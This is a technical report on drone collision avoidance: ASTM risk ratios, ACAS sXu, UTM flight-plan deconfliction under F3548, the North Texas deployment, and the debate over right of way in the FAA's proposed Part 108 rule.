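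*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) multiplies ASTM's limit by the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision, and gets a figure between 0.00018 and 0.0003 for the drone, against 0.0001 for two pilots who can see each other. The paper treats the difference as very small and suggests that a more refined simulation of pilots might lead ASTM to relax its limits. The difference is small in absolute terms, but on these figures a drone that only just met the limit would be about two to three times as likely to collide. That is a weak argument for relaxing the limits unless the refined simulation shows pilots doing much worse.

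### Risk by class of airspace

Outside the United States, many countries assess drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA sorts airspace into four air risk classes by how much crewed traffic it contains. The requirements for detect and avoid (DAA) rise with the class, and in the highest class they are comparable to those for a fully certified drone. In the middle classes, people watching the sky may meet the requirements if they perform well enough.

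F3442 uses the same classes and covers two of them. The last two columns of the table give the failure rates that ASTM derived from SORA's approach.

| SORA class | Typical airspace | Standard | Loss of function | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a, extremely low | Reserved or very remote areas | DAA may be unnecessary | – | – |
| ARC-b, low | Below 500 ft over countryside, away from airports | F3442, Class 1 | under 1 in 100 hours | under 1 in 1,000 hours |
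| ARC-c, medium | Below 500 ft over cities, and some areas near airports | F3442, Class 2 | under 1 in 1,000 hours | under 1 in 10,000 hours |
| ARC-d, high | Where crewed aircraft mostly fly | RTCA and EUROCAE standards | – | – |

ASTM sets the same risk ratios for low-risk and medium-risk airspace and changes only the reliability requirement. These ratios apply to a system in working order, and a separate safety assessment covers failures. SORA's risk ratios also include broken equipment and everything else that can go wrong.

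To combine the risk ratio with the failure rate, suppose that a Class 1 system fails once in 100 hours and that the drone then flies for another hour without protection. It is unprotected about 1% of the time, so a risk ratio of 0.30 becomes 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.307. One failure in 100 hours is a high rate for aviation equipment, but it adds little risk here because the system already lets through three NMACs in ten. Misleading information is worse, because it can send the drone towards an aircraft it would otherwise have missed, and ASTM allows it only a tenth as often.

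The ratio is not useful in the emptiest airspace. If a drone in the far north of Canada practically never meets another aircraft, there are no realistic encounters to simulate and the ratio has no usable denominator. ASTM suggests other measures for such airspace, such as how reliably the drone stays inside its permitted area.

### What changed in 2025

As of the May 2025 edition, ASTM assumes that a drone encounters crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average, so a relative risk limit implies an absolute one. For a drone flying round the clock, four days is 96 flight hours. If 1% of encounters would end in an NMAC without a system, a ratio of 0.30 gives one NMAC in 96 ÷ (0.01 × 0.30) = 32,000 flight hours.

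The new edition also defines a measure for near-collisions between two drones, but leaves the limits for a later edition. It states that meeting the standard fulfils the safety purpose of "see and avoid", and that applicants may use it to show compliance with section 91.113(b) if their authority agrees. An operator can therefore use F3442 to support an application to fly. It also states that the standard cannot be the basis for a technical standard order (TSO), so a manufacturer cannot use it to get a TSO authorisation for a product.

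### ACAS sXu

F3442 names one reference design, ACAS sXu, the small-drone member of the ACAS X family. It uses the same method as the others but has its own cost tables. R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* lists its developers as Lincoln Laboratory, the FAA, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. ASTM International and RTCA agreed to develop the ACAS sXu standard jointly, and RTCA completed it in December 2022 as DO-396.

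DO-396 applies to drones up to 25 feet across, regardless of weight. A drone of that size may not be able to carry the sensors or the computer, so the standard allows any part of the system to be on the drone, on the ground or split between the two. If some of it is on the ground, the designer has to plan for the radio link failing. The logic can run as a network service, with one remote computer sending advisories to drones. Its traffic data can come from the drone's own sensors, from ground stations or from the broadcasts of other drones.

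The choice of sensors is more restricted. Every system needs an ADS-B receiver, and where some aircraft may not be transmitting, it also needs at least one sensor that can detect them.

ACAS sXu issues only one kind of alert, a resolution advisory, which may direct the drone to turn, climb or descend. Unlike ACAS Xu, it has no separate function for remaining well clear. The advisories must come early enough to satisfy both of ASTM's ratios.

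The drone always gives way to crewed aircraft and to large drones. It is not allowed to carry a transponder or ADS-B Out. Riedel's reason is that two aircraft that both manoeuvre without coordinating are more likely to collide than if one of them flies on. If the crewed aircraft cannot detect the drone, its pilot will not react, and the drone can plan around a steady flight path. This argument depends on the drone going undetected. Riedel warns that bright strobe lights could make the drone visible to the pilot, and that experience in service still has to confirm the argument.

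Near the ground, an advisory to descend could fly the drone into a hill. ACAS sXu can represent terrain and obstacles as stationary aircraft, so that its existing logic steers the drone around them. Its tables were not optimised for this, so under DO-396 the function counts only as terrain awareness, not terrain avoidance. Real aircraft take precedence over terrain and obstacles, so the drone will hit a hillside if that is the only way to avoid a helicopter. ICAO's procedures for crewed aircraft put terrain first, because hitting the ground can kill everyone on board. The reverse order is sensible for a drone with nobody on board, though less obviously so above a crowded street, where a crash could hurt people below.

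### When two drones meet

Two small drones that pass 400 feet apart have had an NMAC by the usual definition, although neither was in any danger. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) argues that using the standard NMAC volume for small drones overstates the risk and makes the airspace look fuller than it is. The paper traces the volume's dimensions to a 1969 FAA study group, which relied on pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses.

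In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues reviewed the history of the NMAC definition and found that early FAA studies used a distance of 500 feet in any direction. A 1983 TCAS safety study introduced the cylinder, 500 feet by 100 feet, based mainly on the sizes of the aircraft that would carry TCAS.

They then repeated that reasoning for drones. They set the horizontal distance to at least the sum of the two wingspans, which is 50 feet for two drones with 25-foot wingspans. This is cautious because the wingtips of two such drones can touch only when their centres are within 25 feet of each other. They set the minimum height at 15 feet, which covers most pairs of drones, including ones that bank. They also required that no more than one in ten near-collisions be an actual collision, as aviation has traditionally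 assumed for crewed aircraft. Simulations by Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins laboratory showed that a volume of 50 feet by 15 feet just meets this condition if most drones are much smaller than 25 feet. DO-396 uses these dimensions.

The result depends on the mix of drones, and if typical drones get larger, more than one near-collision in ten will be a collision. Weinert and colleagues acknowledge that the one-in-ten figure came from expert judgement and ask for more work to validate it. A simulator also has to check such a small volume more than once a second, because two drones closing head-on at a combined 120 knots cross its 100-foot width in half a second.

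DO-396 was the first standard to include collision avoidance between small drones, but does not require it. Riedel considers its ideas on how two drones should coordinate a broad draft that gives developers no concrete guidance.

### Flight tests and the Remote ID trial

The first flights with ACAS sXu were in 2018 at Griffiss airport in Rome, New York. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) reports that in some flights the logic ran on the drone and used a small onboard radar to detect intruders and issue advisories. In others it ran as a cloud service within a drone traffic management network. The drone flew up to 1.34 nautical miles from its pilot. These demonstrations showed that both arrangements could work, but didn't measure how often they did.

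In work for the FAA, Bagnall and colleagues tried Remote ID as a cheaper source of traffic data. The FAA requires most small drones to use this system to broadcast their identity, position and velocity by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. It was designed to let people on the ground identify drones, but other drones can receive the broadcasts too. Over six days in Virginia, the team flew 51 head-on encounters between small drones, keeping them 50 feet apart vertically for safety. Some encounters used ACAS sXu, some used NASA's DAIDALUS, and some combined the two.

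The team counted 36 of the 51 encounters as successes, meaning the drone made a reasonable manoeuvre in time. Many of the 15 failures had little to do with the avoidance logic. Errors in the team's own software caused some of the early ones. One Remote ID transmitter did not broadcast its heading, and another gave its altitude relative to the wrong reference surface, although the manufacturers had declared that all the transmitters complied with the FAA's rule. Attempts to have two drones coordinate their manoeuvres failed because one drone was misconfigured.

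The report describes implementing ACAS sXu as the project's most formidable challenge. The team had to write its own version from the published design. That version needed a position report on the intruder every second and could tolerate gaps of 2 or 3 seconds, but Remote ID messages often arrived 5 or more seconds apart, so the team added software to bridge the gaps. A drone's own Remote ID transmitter makes this worse by interfering with the receiver beside it.

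The team also ran simulations to find how far away a drone has to detect another drone, using DAIDALUS with turns, climbs and descents. The table gives the risk ratio for near-collisions, defined as two drones passing within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, for two sizes of well clear volume.

| Detection range | Well clear radius 100 ft | Well clear radius 200 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 328 ft | 0.354 | 0.553 |
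| 656 ft | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| 984 ft | 0.005 | 0.092 |
| 1,312 ft | 0.008 | 0.020 |

Doubling the range from 328 to 656 feet cut the risk by a factor of eight with the smaller volume. The larger volume did worse at every range, which is surprising because it should be more cautious. This may be partly because the team planned miss distances of up to one and a half times the size of the volume, so fewer of the larger volume's encounters would have been near-collisions without the system. Each near-collision that DAIDALUS caused therefore raised the ratio more. In one common case of this, the drone was too close to the ground to descend, so it climbed into the intruder's path.

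### Published results for ACAS sXu

Romani de Oliveira and colleagues at Boeing tested a prototype of ACAS sXu, obtained from the FAA, in the same four-drone simulations they used for DAIDALUS. The drones could avoid each other only by turning. Without a collision avoidance system, at least two drones came within 2,000 feet of each other in 78.5% of the runs. With ACAS sXu, this fell to 4.1%, a ratio of 0.052. When the drones also followed a fixed order of priority, the ratio rose to 0.253, perhaps because that order conflicted with ACAS sXu's own rules for handling several intruders. Romani de Oliveira's team points out that both ratios are well below ASTM's limit of 0.40.

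These results are encouraging, but ASTM requires a different test. F3442 covers encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft, and here every aircraft was a drone running the same software. The figures are also for losses of well clear, so they do not show whether ACAS sXu meets the 0.18 or 0.30 limit on NMACs.

Avoiding traffic with ACAS sXu also took 20.7% extra fuel, compared with 9.7% with DAIDALUS, even though DAIDALUS kept the drones 4,000 feet apart and ACAS sXu only 2,000. Each ACAS sXu run took 78 seconds to compute, compared with 0.065 seconds for DAIDALUS. At 78 seconds each, the full set of 122,416 traffic patterns would take a single processor core 110 days, which is a practical obstacle to checking the system independently.

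### Adoption by 2026

There are few signs that manufacturers have taken up ACAS sXu. The FAA's DAA order of February 2026 adopted the standards for large drones, and most waivers for small ones have relied on ADS-B receivers. The FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes tests of a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, on two drones small enough for ACAS sXu, a ScanEagle and a Skyfish M6, both far less than 25 feet across.

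According to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE publishes industry position report on ACAS sXu standard*, EUROCAE's report ER-032, a position paper from European industry, assesses whether ACAS sXu could be used in the European Union and whether it is compatible with U-space, the EU's airspace for managed drone traffic. Compatibility is hard to judge because, as Riedel noted in April 2025, U-space still had no standards or guidelines for DAA.

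### A fixed algorithm or limits alone

Small drones are a good case for setting risk limits and leaving the design open, because a single algorithm is unlikely to suit them all. A quadcopter can stop in mid-air and drop, which a fixed-wing drone cannot do. To detect other aircraft, one company may rely on microphones and another on radars along a pipeline.

But with limits alone, the applicant has to simulate each new design and convince the authority that the simulated encounters are representative. Small companies may not have the means to do this, and authorities have to assess each case individually. The limits also leave out much that matters to other airspace users. F3442 sets no limit on unnecessary flying, so a system that sends a drone on long detours can pass. Two drones from different makers can also both meet the ratios and still steer into each other, because neither ratio covers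 encounters between drones.

A prescribed algorithm would help with coordination. For large drones, it also lets the committee do most of the simulation in advance, but this is less of an advantage for small drones because DO-396 leaves the choice of sensors largely open. In the worked example, the logic stayed the same, and the sensor and the rate of descent determined the result. Anyone who installs ACAS sXu therefore still has to show that the whole system meets the ratios. In the Remote ID trial, for example, the algorithm was sound enough but received data too infrequently.

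A third option uses the example simulations in F3442, from which ASTM derived requirements for the sensors. According to Riedel, a sensor system that meets those requirements can count as meeting the risk ratios without its developer having to simulate any encounters. This is probably the most practical option for a small manufacturer, as long as its drone flies and reacts much like the ones in ASTM's simulations.

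## Planning flights apart: drone traffic management

ASTM's risk ratios for small drones do not cover encounters between two drones, but delivery companies' routes cross each other above the same suburbs. UAS traffic management (UTM) keeps their drones apart by comparing flight plans before take-off and changing any that overlap. No air traffic controller takes part. Operators run UTM services themselves or buy them from a supplier, under the regulator's rules.

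NASA, the FAA and industry began developing UTM in 2015. NASA ran a series of increasingly difficult field trials. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*, a study from the last of these trials, describes planning flights apart as the first layer of separation in NASA's concept. ASTM approved a standard for UTM services in December 2021. According to the FAA's *UFT Final Report* (2023), a later field test demonstrated this kind of planning and better security for the data that services exchange. Commercial operators began using UTM around Dallas in 2024.

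### One flight from plan to landing

The standard, F3548, is ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). It requires an operator to first declare an operational intent, a set of airspace volumes that each have a start and end time. A delivery flight normally has a chain of volumes along its route, while a survey flight may have one large volume over the whole site. The operator makes the volumes big enough to allow for wind, navigation errors and a late departure. Other companies see only the volumes, so they don't need to know anything about the drone's performance.

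The operator's service then searches for nearby plans in a shared directory called the Discovery and Synchronization Service. The directory stores only each plan's approximate location on a coarse map and the contact details of the service that manages it. Because the map is coarse, a search returns every overlapping plan but also some that are only close. The operator's service fetches the full volumes of these plans directly from the services that manage them and compares them with the volumes in the operator's plan. Each plan has a version number that changes with every edit, so a service can check that it has the latest version.

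Two flight plans conflict if a volume of airspace in one shares at least one point with a volume in the other and the two volumes overlap in time. Regulators decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may conflict. If equal-priority flights may not conflict, the flight planned first keeps its plan and the later one has to change. ASTM deliberately left the method of resolving conflicts open, so one company may delay its flight while another reroutes. Sometimes no conflict-free route exists and the flight cannot go ahead.

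A plan without forbidden conflicts becomes "accepted", and then "activated" when the operator is ready to fly. During the flight, a monitoring service can compare the drone's position reports with its planned volumes. If the drone leaves them, or the reports stop for too long, the flight becomes "nonconforming". The service adds volumes covering everywhere the drone may go, even where these overlap other plans, and notifies the services managing flights nearby. Those services can request the drone's position, and their operators decide how to react. The flight returns to normal if the drone gets back to a conflict-free plan. If this takes too long, the flight becomes "contingent" and stays that way until it ends.

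### Two overlapping plans

Suppose two drones each fly at 60 feet per second (about 36 knots), one east and one north, and their routes cross. Each needs 50 seconds to fly through a volume 3,000 feet long, and each operator adds 10 seconds before and after that time. Distances are measured from a common reference point.

| | Drone A, flying east | Drone B, flying north |
|---|---|---|
| East–west position | 3,000 to 6,000 ft | 4,900 to 5,100 ft |
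| North–south position | −100 to 100 ft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft |
| Height | 150 to 250 ft | 200 to 300 ft |
| Time | 10:02:10 to 10:03:20 | 10:03:05 to 10:04:15 |

The volumes conflict because they share a square 200 feet across, between heights of 200 and 250 feet, for 15 seconds. If drone A's plan was accepted first, drone B can remove the conflict by leaving 20 seconds later or flying 60 feet higher.

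The drones were unlikely to collide anyway. If both are on schedule, drone A passes the crossing at 10:02:53 and drone B at 10:03:40, when drone A is 2,800 feet away. The conflict exists because each volume reserves its whole length for 70 seconds. If both operators had split their volumes into three 1,000-foot sections, each with its own times, drone A's last reservation at the crossing would have ended at 10:03:20 and drone B's would have begun at 10:03:22, so neither flight would have had to change. ASTM lets the operator choose the number of volumes, but notes that using a few large ones causes false conflicts and using very many small ones wastes computation.

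### Keeping to the plan

A conflict-free plan is useful only if the drone follows it. F3548 requires operators to plan flights so that the drone is inside its volumes for at least 95% of the flight time. On a 20-minute flight, that allows one minute outside. A drone flying at 60 feet per second covers 3,600 feet in that minute, and the percentage doesn't limit how far it strays or how long each excursion lasts.

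A separate service, aggregate conformance monitoring, checks each operator's record over many flights and notifies the operator of a persistent shortfall. The operator may have drawn the volumes badly or misjudged the drone's performance, or its procedures may be faulty.

The volumes that the operator declares before take-off set the standard for that flight. Checking whether the drone stayed inside them requires only the plan and a log of its positions. The check is the same whether a person, a conventional autopilot or a neural network flew the drone, and it requires no access to the software. By contrast, deciding whether a pilot stayed "well clear" requires judgement, and estimating a risk ratio requires a large set of simulated encounters.

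But operators could make the standard easy to meet by declaring volumes much larger than they need. ASTM intends volumes to be as small as the safety target allows, because oversized ones take airspace from everyone else. Where the first plan has priority, an operator who reserves too much airspace early can block its competitors. The 2021 edition has no fairness requirements, but it does require logging data that could support them later.

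A drone may also leave its planned volumes for a good reason, such as avoiding a helicopter, but it is still nonconforming. Under the ASTM standard, if the manoeuvre does not fit inside the plan and the service cannot find a conflict-free update, the flight may have to become contingent. The conformance record therefore needs to include the reason the drone left its volumes.

Staying inside the volumes 95% of the time does not by itself guarantee a given level of safety either. In *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024) calculated the collision risk for pairs of plans that do not overlap. They assumed that each drone's position is normally distributed, with a 95% probability of being inside its volume, and that neither drone tries to avoid the other. The table gives collisions per flight hour for two plans that are active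 together for one minute, out of one hour of total flight time.

| Layout | No gap required | With a gap |
|---|---|---|
| At an acute angle | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ (500 ft) |
| Side by side | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (100 ft) |

All four cases satisfy F3548, but the highest risk is nearly 4,000 times the lowest because of a gap of only 100 feet. Each drone may spend 5% of its time outside its volume, and two parallel volumes that touch have no space between them to allow for this. Xue and colleagues therefore propose replacing the ban on overlaps with a requirement to keep plans far enough apart, in space or time, to meet a target level of safety. Larger volumes would need larger gaps, because drones that leave them could stray further.

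The calculated risks are accurate only if the assumed distribution is. A gust or a navigation fault may push a drone much further off course than a normal distribution predicts, so Xue and colleagues want operators to record drones' positions and check the assumption. They also found that the layout of the flight plans changed the risk by a factor of about 100. A service could therefore pass an approval test with mostly crossing routes but fail one with parallel routes, much as the choice of encounters can determine a risk ratio.

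### Testing services from rival companies

A planning service that works perfectly on its own can still fail to find a competitor's flight, so F3548 specifies the format of messages between services and the directory. It leaves most of the connection between a service and its own operators to the company that runs the service. Xue and colleagues count 125 requirements in the standard, including 24 for conflict detection and three for aggregate conformance monitoring.

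Companies can check many of these requirements with a test harness, software that simulates the operators. To test the ban on conflicts, the harness might plan a flight through company A's service and then submit an overlapping flight to company B's. Company B's service should find the first flight through the directory and refuse the second. If the harness then cancels the first flight and resubmits the second, company B's service should accept it. A region often has a separate test copy of the directory so that the imaginary flights do not block real ones. InterUSS, an open-source project, publishes a working implementation of the directory and automated tests.

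The FAA uses such tests in its approvals. Its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires companies that offer conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted test harness, though the report need not include detailed results. These tests can show that two services exchange plans correctly, but checking whether the volumes contain the drones on a windy day requires flight data.

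### North Texas

In 2023 the FAA added collisions between drones to its safety policy. It chose North Texas for its first operational evaluation of drone traffic management because several companies wanted to deliver to the same Dallas suburbs. It limited the evaluation to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet above the ground and to operators and suppliers who had agreed to share data.

Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) reports that in summer 2024 the FAA accepted the use of UTM by the delivery companies Wing, Zipline and DroneUp and the software supplier ANRA Technologies. Wing and Zipline were the first to get approval to fly in the same airspace without people on the ground watching the drones, according to Dallas Innovates' *Drone History Made in North Texas with First FAA-Approved Commercial Flights*. UAS Vision's *FAA Makes Drone History in Dallas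 Area* quotes an FAA programme manager who called it the first time the agency had "recognized a third-party to safely manage drone-to-drone interactions".

The companies also had to agree on how to govern a system that none of them owned. Their agreement covers who may join and how to settle disputes. One committee handles administration and new members, and another handles technical changes. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* summarises a report by the Mid-Atlantic Aviation Partnership, the Virginia Tech group that coordinated much of this work. The companies put conflict detection and aggregate conformance monitoring into service. The lessons in the summary are mostly organisational, such as documenting a repeatable approval process and running simulated operations before live ones.

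Five companies took part at first. According to Unmanned Airspace, there were 13 after a year, with operations in Arkansas, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, and 17 by January 2026. It also reports that in January and February 2026, Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around Little Elm and Wylie, two towns near Dallas. By June, Flytrex was reporting nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlapped with other operators, in a press release published by sUAS News as *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). The companies themselves reported no conflicts (DRONELIFE, 2026).

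These numbers are good evidence that rival companies can run a shared planning system every day. Babiarz, Boekholt and colleagues, who are officers of the UTM industry's association and of InterUSS, also write in *It works! Lessons from GUTMA’s Harmonized Skies 2024* that the system works well to reduce the risk of collisions between drones. Traffic so far is too light to settle that point. Even if 8,000 deliveries produce no collisions, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about one in 2,700 deliveries. The number of collisions that planning prevented is also unknown, because flights in "overlapping airspace" would not necessarily have met without UTM.

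### Certifying the service provider

The FAA has approved these services case by case, through letters to individual companies. Its August 2025 proposal for flights beyond visual line of sight would replace this with a general process. Part 108 of the proposal covers drone operations, and Part 146 covers "automated data service providers", including the companies that run UTM services. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that providers would need a certificate and that the FAA would regulate them as air agencies, a category that includes flight schools. An operator could get its own service approved instead of hiring an outside supplier, according to *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) from NBAA, the US business aviation association.

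UTM companies welcomed the idea. Amit Ganjoo of ANRA told Butterworth-Hayes in *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM* that Part 146 was "the missing regulatory link for UTM". A certificate would make the provider directly accountable to the FAA for a service many operators depend on. The US Department of Transportation describes the proposed regulations as performance-based, so a standard such as F3548 would be one way to show compliance.

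Binding rules have applied in the European Union since January 2023. A member state can designate an area as U-space airspace, where drone operators must use a certified service provider. The provider must authorise each flight and supply remote identification, as well as information on airspace restrictions and other traffic. Conformance monitoring is compulsory only where the member state requires it. Among flights of equal priority, the first to apply gets the airspace. Crewed aircraft that enter U-space airspace without an air traffic control service must make themselves electronically conspicuous, but they do not file volumes.

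European guidance names F3548 as a possible means of compliance. ASTM is now revising the standard to close gaps it found through demonstrations and by comparing it with the U-space regulation. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists the main topics as priority, negotiation between operators, fairness, and more flexibility to allow conflicts.

### Aircraft outside the system

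ASTM estimates that planning flights apart cuts the probability of a mid-air collision between drones by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. It says the two variables that matter most are how often drones leave their plans and how many operators take part.

Participation matters so much because planning can separate two drones only if both are in the system. If 90% of drones take part and any two are equally likely to meet, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs have coordinated plans. The other 19% keep their full risk, so even perfect planning would cut the total risk by a factor of only about five. Cutting it by a factor of 100 would require more than 99% of drones to take part. Delivery companies that have signed the same agreement can reach that level among themselves, but hobbyists may fly through the same airspace without filing anything.

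Most crewed aircraft do not take part in drone traffic management. F3548 covers them only when an authorised body publishes a "constraint", a volume around a planned crewed flight. The service must then tell drone operators about the constraint, but complying with it is up to them. A helicopter that takes off on an emergency call without a published constraint does not appear in the plans. Drone operators therefore need a second system for crewed traffic. One commercial operator that GAO met has an operations centre where staff watch nearby aircraft by ADS-B In and direct the drones away from them. The FAA's proposal to change the rules on who must give way in such an encounter is disputed.

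### Planning ahead or resolving conflicts in flight

Companies disagree about how far flight planning can keep aircraft apart. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported in 2026 that Wing and Robinson Helicopter, a US maker of light helicopters, differ over "strategic" and "dynamic" deconfliction. Strategic deconfliction separates flights by changing their plans, as UTM does now, while dynamic deconfliction resolves conflicts in flight using the aircraft's current positions and movements.

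Planning suits delivery drones because their operators know the routes in advance and can easily delay a flight by half a minute. It also prevents most close encounters, so drones rely less on sensors and last-minute manoeuvres. In an earlier interview, Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, the co-chair of ASTM's working group said the first version of the standard would cover conflict detection and conformance monitoring. Later versions would add priority flights, crewed flights and negotiation over airspace.

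One argument for resolving conflicts in flight is that some traffic does not follow a plan. Commercial UAV News argues that low-altitude airspace is too diverse and changeable to organize into orderly flows, and that operators also need timely coordination in the air when a mission changes. For example, a helicopter crew searching for a missing person can't declare a useful route in advance, and reserving all the airspace they might use would close the area to drones.

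The other argument is about density. In an FAA pilot programme, test sites flew 10 or more drones within 0.2 square nautical miles, and Unmanned Airspace's *FAA UPP2 research suggests high density BVLOS UTM operations possible* reports that the planning methods of the time made such traffic hard to sustain. At that density, each drone has an area about 860 feet square. Drone A's volume in the example above, 3,000 feet by 200, would cover an area four-fifths that size for 70 seconds, though the drone needs very little of it at any moment. Skypuzzler, which is developing a "digital air traffic controller", makes a similar case for its product in Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*. Xue and colleagues also accept that banning overlapping plans is efficient only in light traffic.

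Most of this is compatible with using both methods, and NASA's concept always had more than one layer. The harder question is how much safety each must provide. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) lists as open questions whether planning alone can meet the target level of safety and when operators also need live warnings about drones that have left their plans.

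Whether a system resolves conflicts before or during flight also affects how regulators can check it. F3548 excludes conflict resolution in flight, so a company can't use the standard to show that its system does this safely. The right manoeuvre in flight depends on what the other aircraft does, so the drone has no fixed volumes to stay inside, and its developer has to go back to simulating large numbers of encounters.

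## Who must give way: the dispute over the US rule for BVLOS drones

Under Part 107, the 2016 US rules for small drones, a delivery drone must currently yield to every other aircraft, even a helicopter that has filed no plan with a drone traffic service. The drone's operator must also keep it in sight, so they can usually see the aircraft they have to yield to.

On a BVLOS flight, the operator must still give way to other aircraft but cannot see them. By December 2025 the FAA had approved 1,000 or more waivers for such flights. Most rely on ADS-B In, which picks up only aircraft that broadcast their position. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for BVLOS flights at up to 400 feet. In many encounters, it would instead require the pilot of a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting to give way to the drone.

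### What drones can detect

Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B In is the most effective technology for finding aircraft that broadcast their position. One company said its drones pick up such aircraft a few miles away. At a closing speed of 150 knots, three nautical miles gives 72 seconds of warning. The signal also includes the aircraft's velocity, which helps the operator choose a manoeuvre. But hills block the signal, so it is least dependable at the low heights where small drones fly.

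According to the 25 organisations and experts that GAO interviewed, each type of sensor for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position has a weakness. Clouds can interfere with cameras, which can also mistake birds for aircraft. Microphones pick up wind and road noise, and work best in quiet, remote places. Ground radar works day and night, but some models have a short range and are hard to move, which ties the operator to one area. GAO did not measure how often each sensor finds an aircraft in time, which a regulator would need to know before requiring a particular sensor.

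### The proposal

The FAA (2025) published its proposal on 7 August 2025. In a later notice, the FAA summarised the change as giving drones under Part 108 "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield when the crewed aircraft is:

- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device;
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
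- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five categories, such as the centre of a large city.

Under a separate requirement, only drones in Class B or C airspace, or over Category 5 areas, would need to detect and avoid aircraft that are not broadcasting their position. Elsewhere, a drone could rely on broadcasts alone to detect other aircraft.

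The four exceptions do not apply in "shielded areas". The draft text, reproduced in the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), defines these as areas within 50 feet of power lines, substations, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, where the owner has given permission, plus any others the FAA designates. A drone there would not have to yield even to an aircraft that is broadcasting its position. Operators could fly this way only "where no manned aircraft are expected to operate", so pilots' safety would depend on a prediction about traffic instead of a sensor.

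The draft also drops the phrase "well clear". A drone that must yield may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless at a safe distance", and the operator must determine that distance by a method the FAA accepts. The FAA could therefore accept a numerical standard such as ASTM's F3442.

AOPA (2025), the private pilots' association, pointed out in its comments that two parts of the proposal do not quite match. The new paragraph in the general flight rules, 91.113(h), denies drones right of way over aircraft in Class B or C airspace. The paragraph on when drone operators must yield, 108.195(a), mentions only airports, heliports and broadcasting. A helicopter flying in Class C airspace without broadcasting, away from any airport or heliport, would therefore have right of way under 91.113(h), but 108.195(a) would not require the drone's operator to yield to it.

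### Four encounters

The table applies the FAA's summary and the draft text on shielded areas to four cases. The field, the airfield and the power line are outside Class B and C airspace.

| Encounter | Who has right of way | Must drones there be able to detect silent aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| A crop duster without ADS-B Out sprays a field | Drone | No |
| A glider with no electrical system lands at a country airfield | Glider | No |
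| A police helicopter flies over a city centre with its ADS-B Out switched off, as the FAA has authorised | Helicopter | Yes |
| A crop duster with ADS-B Out climbs over a power line that a drone is inspecting | Drone | No |

The crop duster's pilot has to avoid the drone when they meet over the field. An FAA circular from 2016, since replaced, gave 12.5 seconds as the average time a person needs to react. A crop duster at 125 knots and a drone at 40 knots, flying head-on, close about 3,500 feet in that time, so the pilot would have to spot the drone from two-thirds of a mile away while flying a few feet above the crop.

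At an airfield, a drone must yield to a glider that it is not required to be able to detect. EAA (2025), an association of recreational pilots and aircraft builders, says drones would also have to avoid airports, heliports and seaplane bases, so this encounter should be rare. But AOPA found no definition of where an arrival begins or a departure ends, and asked whether private airstrips count.

Only over the city centre does the drone have both the duty to yield and a sensor that can find the aircraft.

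At the power line, the crop duster's pilot must give way to the drone even with the equipment bought and switched on. But if the drone's operator should have expected a crop duster there, the flight does not qualify as shielded and the drone must yield. The pilot cannot tell which applies, because it depends on what the operator expected and on whether the power company gave permission.

### The case made by pilots' groups

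Existing right-of-way rules mostly favour the aircraft that is less able to manoeuvre, which is why a balloon has priority over a glider and a glider over an aeroplane. AOPA argues that a drone that can stop in mid-air belongs at the bottom of that order. It would make an exception for a highly visible drone hovering at an inspection site. Otherwise it wants drones to give way to all crewed aircraft and to be able to detect all of them, in all airspace. Nine other organisations, including groups for helicopter operators, balloonists, parachutists and aerial firefighters, signed a joint statement with similar demands.

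Their best evidence is a 2017 study in which researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University modelled how well pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots could see small drones. The probability of detection was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones of the size hobbyists fly. At 125 knots, a typical speed for a crop duster, the chance of seeing even a large drone in time was below 10%. These results come from a model, but they agree with pilots' reports, and nobody in the dispute has offered evidence that pilots can reliably see small drones.

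The same evidence weakens AOPA's own argument that all operators share responsibility for avoiding collisions. If pilots almost never see small drones in time, they can do little to meet that responsibility. The National Agricultural Aviation Association says that drones must have the "dominant role" in avoiding collisions because pilots of other aircraft cannot detect them by eye or electronically.

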